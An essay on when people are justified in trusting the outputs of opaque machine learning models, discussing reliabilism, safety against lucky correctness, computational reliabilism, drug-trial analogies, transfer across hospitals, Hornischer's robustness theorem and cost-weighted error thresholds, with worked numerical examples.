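People rely on many things whose workings they cannot explain, such as their own eyesight, because those things usually give the right answer. The philosophical theory behind this habit is reliabilism. Its best-known form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) traces to a 1979 paper by Alvin Goldman, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. On this view, a doctor could be justified in believing a model's output without knowing the reasons for it.

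### Reliable over which cases

Suppose a model names the objects in street photographs. In a test on 1,000 photographs, it is correct on 98% of the 900 taken by day and 60% of the 100 taken at night, or 94.2% overall. A user who receives an output for a night photograph needs to know which of these figures applies. Measuring reliability over every possible input would be even less useful, because most arrangements of pixels are meaningless static and the model would still name objects in them. Measuring it over only the photograph in question would make the process either 100% or 0% reliable, so calling the output "justified" would mean only that it was true.

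According to Grote and colleagues, the philosopher Stefan Buijsman argues that reliability over a local range of cases is enough. The range consists of inputs close to the actual one on some measure of similarity, and it has to be large enough to show that the model's success is not an accident. The relevant figure for the night photograph is therefore about 60%. Buijsman would also restrict the range by subject, since a model may recognise cats well and printers badly.

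Within that range he counts the objects a model misses as well as those it reports, which seems the wrong measure for someone who already has an output. Suppose the model reports a pedestrian in 20 night photographs, correctly in 19 of them, and misses pedestrians in 21 others. It succeeds in 19 of these 41 cases, or 46%, but a user who sees it report a pedestrian can be 95% confident that the report is correct. The missed pedestrians matter to a carmaker deciding whether to install the model.

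Testing only on cases that closely resemble the one in hand also leaves fewer cases, which usually makes the measured reliability less certain. By Hoeffding's inequality, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about four percentage points for all 1,000 photographs and about 14 for the 100 night ones.

### Right answers by luck

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, thinks that even a reliable model may not deserve trust. He takes trusting a model to mean treating its output as sufficient grounds for belief, which he argues people should do only when they are in a position to know that the output is correct. His main example is a model that learned to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The X-rays of infected and uninfected patients came from different collections, which showed different amounts of space above the patient's shoulders, and the model used that difference.

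Someone who looks at a clock stopped at 8:14 when it happens to be 8:14 gets the time right by luck, and would get it wrong a minute later. Vandenburgh also compares learned models to a court case about a bus crash. One company runs 80% of the buses in a city, so blaming it for any crash would be right about 80% of the time, but that percentage has no connection with the particular crash. Similarly, if 2% of patients have a disease, a model that always answers "healthy" is right 98% of the time without using any information about the patient.

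On his account, these cases lack safety. A belief is safe if it is true in all similar situations in which the person would still hold it. Likewise, a model's output is safe if it would be correct in all similar situations in which the model would still give it. The COVID model did worse when researchers tested it on images that combined healthy lungs with backgrounds from infected patients' X-rays. Some of its correct diagnoses may therefore have been unsafe.

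A model can be safe even if an irrelevant feature affects its calculations. Suppose x and y are each 0 or 1, and a model reports that x is 1 whenever x + 0.3xy exceeds 0.5. An explanation of the output could reasonably mention y, since y affects the sum, but the model is right in all four possible cases. A model can also be safe even if some conceivable trick would fool it, because tampering with its inputs matters only where it is likely enough to happen. Similarly, people can know that they are looking at a zebra even though a zoo could paint a mule to look like one.

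The same output can be safe in one setting and unsafe in another. If a model mistakes SARS for COVID-19, its COVID diagnoses may be safe in a hospital that almost never sees SARS. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even its correct COVID diagnoses are unsafe. Vandenburgh warns that the number of changed pixels is a poor measure of how similar two situations are. Moving a patient a few centimetres changes many pixels, while a hacker could give a healthy patient an X-ray identical to an infected patient's.

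This standard suits a diagnosis better than a forecast. No yes-or-no forecast of remission is safe, whether a model or a doctor makes it, because some patients recover and other very similar patients do not. A doctor may still know that about 70% of such patients recover. A probabilistic forecast can therefore meet Vandenburgh's condition if the probability is right for groups of similar patients.

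### Reliability without transparency

Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, develops a version of reliabilism for algorithms, called computational reliabilism. An output is justified if it comes from a system that produces correct outputs most of the time over an appropriate range of cases. Durán means the system's tendency to be right, so a good record by itself is not enough. The evidence for that tendency consists of what he calls reliability indicators, which fall into three groups:

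- **Technical performance** covers error rates, the handling of data, tests on unfamiliar cases, and whether similar methods have worked before.
- **Scientific practice** covers the expertise of the people who build and use the system, and how well its categories and assumptions fit established knowledge.
- **Social assessment** covers the debates in which other researchers try to replicate the results, compare them with what they already know, and decide how much error to accept.

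No single indicator of reliability is decisive, and the importance of each varies with the context. A system may be reliable only locally. Durán gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It was successful in the American market, although reporters found many of the claims about it exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to those of local doctors. Agreement with local doctors is an imperfect measure of reliability, because disagreement may reflect different local practice as well as mistakes.

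None of the three groups requires anyone to trace how the algorithm computed an output. Durán argues that such a trace could not justify the output, since it would refer to the same functions that produced it. He illustrates this with a network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 on over 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people. Its area under the curve was 0.954, which means that a randomly chosen criminal got a higher score than a randomly chosen non-criminal 95.4% of the time. Durán misreads this as about 95% correct classifications.

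Wu and Zhang also retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%. This is evidence against overfitting but does not rule out a shortcut. If the two groups' photographs had come from different sources, the network could have learned to tell the sources apart and would still have failed on random labels. Durán's own objection is that the category "criminal" depends on laws and social circumstances, and nothing in the network connected it with research on crime. The network therefore does badly on the second group of indicators, regardless of its score.

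His argument against transparency is convincing when the aim is to prove an output correct. But looking inside a model can still reveal a fault, as when researchers saw that the COVID model was using the space above patients' shoulders. Ratti and Zuchowski similarly argue in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?* that explanation tools can expose a shortcut, even though they may not show that a model works.

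Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, finds the conditions of computational reliabilism too vague to apply. An earlier version of the view required a reliable model to be more likely to be correct than an unreliable one, so a model slightly better than a very bad predecessor would count as reliable. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, asks how the view's reliability indicators pass justification on to an output, and whether an artefact's reliability can be separated from its internal features. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, accept the general approach but argue that any assessment must include the ethical stakes and the people who use the system.

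The most serious objection, from Grote and colleagues, is that the theory depends on a well-ordered practice but assumes that one already exists. Expert judgement and a history of successful use are good evidence only where practitioners already know how to use a model well, and introducing a model can unsettle that knowledge. Judges, for example, disagree about how much weight to give an algorithm's estimate of a defendant's risk.

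The charge is strongest where people cannot find out independently whether the model was right. If a judge jails a defendant because of a high risk score, nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released. The charge is weaker for a forecast of remission, because people learn the outcome after three months whatever the experts think of the model.

### The comparison with drug trials

Doctors prescribe many drugs without fully understanding how they work, because randomised trials have shown that the drugs help. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should treat opaque models the same way. An advantage of his proposal is that a trial can show whether patients benefit, which a test of accuracy cannot do because a more accurate diagnosis does not always lead to better health.

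One such trial, which Ratti and Zuchowski describe, randomly assigned 80,033 women in a breast-screening programme to have their scans read either by two people or by one person with an AI system. Early results showed similar rates of cancer detection and much less work for staff in the AI group. The trial tested a person working with the system, so its results may not apply to a clinic that lets the system work alone.

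Grote doubts that results for models carry over to new settings as well as results for drugs. If a drug trial includes all the relevant groups of patients, doctors often assume that the drug's average effect will be similar elsewhere. A model can fail at another hospital in the same city because that hospital uses different cameras or labels its data differently. Grote mentions a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists in development. It could not grade many of the images from a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. Drugs and models differ only in degree here, since a drug's average effect also changes when the mix of patients changes.

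Ratti and Zuchowski think London's comparison suggests a research strategy but cannot prove that trials will work for models. A drug helps only certain patients at certain doses and schedules, and a main purpose of clinical research is to find these limits. Developers could do the same for a model by stating who should use it, on what equipment, with what data and for what purpose. A hospital could then check whether its conditions match. For example, if developers tested a model only as a source of advice, the hospital would have no grounds for letting it make the decision.

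### Trusting models that do not transfer

A model can deserve trust even if it fails outside the setting it was built in. A hospital that uses a model only on its own patients, as Chekroud's team proposed, does not need the model to work in another town. It still needs some transfer, because next year's patients may differ from this year's. But the hospital only has to expect the model to keep working through the changes likely to happen there, and it can keep checking whether the model does.

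A model may also be trustworthy if it gives no answer on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose 700 of 1,000 patients resemble those in the training data and 300 do not, and the model errs on 5% of the familiar patients and 40% of the unfamiliar ones. Its error rate is 15.5% if it answers for everyone and 5% if it answers only for familiar patients. Achieving the lower rate requires a detector that can recognise unfamiliar patients.

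| Share of unfamiliar patients the detector catches | Patients who get an answer | Errors among the answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 15.5% |
| 20% | 940 | 13.9% |
| 80% | 760 | 7.8% |
| All | 700 | 5.0% |

With such a detector, the predictions no longer have to be accurate for unfamiliar patients, but the detector has to work on patients unlike any its developers have seen. The detector also cannot help when patients look familiar but the relation between their characteristics and the outcome has changed.

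Transfer matters least when something else checks each output, as a computer can for many of the proofs that OpenAI released in 2026. The check has to be more accurate when the model is less accurate. Suppose a model solves 360 of 4,000 mathematical problems and writes a plausible but wrong proof for each of the rest. If human reviewers accepted every correct proof and only 5% of the wrong ones, they would accept 182 wrong proofs, about a third of all the proofs they accepted. A computer's proof checker would accept only the 360 correct proofs, without having to generalise from examples.

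A model's outputs can therefore be trusted even if the model does not transfer. But if the new cases come from a different source than the test cases, at least one of the model, the detector and the checker has to keep working on cases unlike those in the test.

### Distrusting models that do transfer

A model that has succeeded in every setting tried so far may still fail in the next one. To be 95% confident that a model fails in fewer than one setting in ten, a tester needs 29 successes in a row. That calculation assumes that the tester chose the settings at random from those in which people will use the model. Hospitals that volunteer for a study, for example, may keep better records than those that do not.

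A model can also succeed in many settings because it relies on a shortcut that happens to work in all of them. Suppose that doctors in every hospital in a region X-ray the sickest patients with portable machines, and a model predicts serious illness by recognising images from those machines. Its accuracy carries over to every hospital in the region. If one hospital starts using portable machines for everyone, the model will predict serious illness for all its patients.

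Reliabilists could say that the earlier outputs were justified, since they were reliable over the range of cases that occurred. Vandenburgh could reply that they were unsafe, because a hospital could easily have bought more portable machines. But even if the model's accurate outputs were justified, they added nothing, because the doctor who ordered the portable X-ray already knew that the patient was very ill. A test of transfer would show this only if it compared the model's predictions with what the doctor knew beforehand.

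In some uses, the person affected is owed a reason. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* distinguishes moral from epistemic justification in machine learning, and suggests that people generally adopt reliabilism without saying so. The bus case shows why reliability may not be enough. If each company causes crashes in proportion to its share of the buses, a rule that always blames the largest company will be right 80% of the time in any city where that company runs 80% of the buses. But the company would pay for every crash, including the fifth caused by its competitors.

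The objection applies to individual decisions too. A bank may know that its model is right about 95% of applicants, but an applicant rejected because of a mistake in the records needs to know which record to correct. The reason given must be faithful to the model, since an invented one would send the applicant to the wrong record. This doesn't make the model a worse predictor, and the bank may be justified in trusting it to estimate losses across thousands of loans but still be wrong to refuse a loan on its prediction alone.

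### Hornischer's theorem

A natural demand is that a trustworthy model should not change its answer when its input changes only slightly. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves that a simple version of this demand is far too strong. In his main example, a model reads handwritten digits, and one of its behaviours is to label a picture "2". The argument runs as follows:

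1. If people can trust a behaviour, then whenever the model shows it on one input, it also shows it on every input within some fixed distance e.
2. A chain of realistic inputs joins any two realistic inputs, with each step in the chain shorter than e.
3. Suppose the model shows a trusted behaviour on input A but not on input B.
4. By step 1, the model also shows it on the next input in the chain from A to B, then on the one after that, and so on until B.
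5. This contradicts step 3, so the model shows every trusted behaviour either on all inputs or on none.

If a model scores patients' risk from 0 to 100 and flags everyone above 50, and similar patients' scores can differ by up to 1, it may flag a patient at 50.4 but not a similar patient at 49.6. Changing the threshold would create the same problem for patients near the new one.

Step 2 is doubtful for some tasks. In digit recognition, for example, if pictures halfway between a 2 and a 7 do not count as realistic, the inputs fall into separate clusters, and the argument shows only that a trusted behaviour is all or nothing within each cluster. That result is harmless when each cluster contains only one digit, but it is a problem for quantities like age or blood pressure, where real patients fill the whole range.

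Hornischer therefore also proves a more general theorem, which drops step 2 and leaves open what counts as a similar input. A model shows a behaviour robustly on an input if, roughly, it also shows it on all similar inputs. He assumes four principles:

- **Factivity:** if the model shows a behaviour robustly on an input, it shows it on that input.
- **Robustness:** whenever the model shows a trusted behaviour, it shows it robustly.
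- **Countermodels:** if the model fails to show a trusted behaviour on some input, there is also an input on which it robustly fails to show it. For example, a clearly written 2 should be robustly not a 7.
- **Moore-closure:** if people can trust a behaviour, they can also trust that a small change to the input will not trick the model into it.

Together they imply that a trusted behaviour has no borderline inputs, meaning inputs on which the model lacks the behaviour but shows it on something similar. If there were one, a small change to it would trick the model into the behaviour, so the model would not be "untrickable" there. By Moore-closure, being untrickable is itself a trusted behaviour. By Countermodels, there must then be an input around which every similar input is borderline. But the model lacks the behaviour on all borderline inputs, so no small change to this input could trick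 the model into the behaviour. The input would then be both borderline and not borderline, which is impossible.

One response is to let the required distance shrink near a boundary. The patient at 50.4 then passes, because every score within 0.4 also gets a flag. This version gives up Countermodels, since there are borderline inputs but no region consists entirely of them. Hornischer considers this version too weak. A typical neural network that answers "yes" when its score exceeds 0.9 satisfies it automatically, however badly it was trained.

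He finds a probabilistic version more promising. A behaviour is robust on an input if the model would show it with a probability above some threshold, such as 70%, when the input changes at random and small changes are the most likely. This can allow behaviour that is neither universal nor absent, again by giving up Countermodels. His example has only two inputs, *a* and *b*, and a threshold of two thirds. A random change leaves *a* unchanged 75% of the time and turns *b* into *a* 50% of the time. A behaviour that occurs only on *a* is therefore robust on *a*, but on *b* it is neither robustly present nor robustly absent, because both probabilities are 50%.

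The probabilistic version does not solve the problem with the ordinary threshold in the risk example. If random changes have a standard deviation of 1, a patient at 50.4 would still get a flag only about 66% of the time. Requiring 70% would therefore again make the flag untrustworthy, even though most flagged patients may be far from the boundary.

The Robustness principle seems wrong for some tasks. A program that correctly reports whether people are at least 18 must change its answer on their eighteenth birthday. It treats nearly identical inputs differently because the right answers differ, yet it is trustworthy. The program meets Vandenburgh's safety condition, which requires the output to be correct in similar cases and allows it to change when the truth does.

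Where the line between correct answers is less sharp, a developer can require only that similar inputs never get opposite answers. A model that flags patients who score above 51, clears those who score below 49 and refers the rest to a doctor meets this requirement for changes of up to one point. The theorem does not apply to this model because it concerns behaviour that must stay the same, whereas a tiny change in the input can still turn a flag into a referral.

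### A stated range and a stated cost

A defensible condition for trusting a model's predictions has to say where the model must work and how much error is acceptable. In the notation for risk, it is

R_Q(f) ≤ t for every distribution Q in a stated range

where the loss reflects the cost of each kind of error, and t is the highest average cost that the use can bear. The user also needs evidence that the cases will stay within the range, that the model meets the limit there, and that the costs are realistic. Grote and colleagues likewise say that the cost of errors in a field should determine how much accuracy a model may lose.

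Whether the established-schizophrenia model is worth using can depend on how harmful each kind of error is. The model's balanced accuracy was 63.5% among first-episode patients, about 32% of whom did not reach remission. Suppose it correctly classifies 63.5% of those who remit and 63.5% of those who don't, and a clinic starts clozapine for everyone it expects not to remit. Among 100 patients, the clinic would miss about 12 who needed the drug and treat about 25 who did not. In the table, each unnecessary treatment counts as 1 unit of harm.

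| Policy for 100 patients | If a missed patient costs 1 | If a missed patient costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the model | 36.5 | 59.9 |
| Treat nobody early | 32 | 96 |
| Treat everybody early | 68 | 68 |

If the two kinds of error are equally bad, the clinic does better to ignore the model. If missing a patient is three times as bad as the other error, following the model is the best of the three policies, even though its accuracy in the new setting is the same.

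One successful test in another trial is weak evidence that this model would predict accurately in ordinary clinics, and the harm from its errors is even less certain. To estimate the harm of missing a patient, the clinic would need to know how much early clozapine helps the patients whom the model flags. That would require a trial that randomly assigns some of them to receive it.
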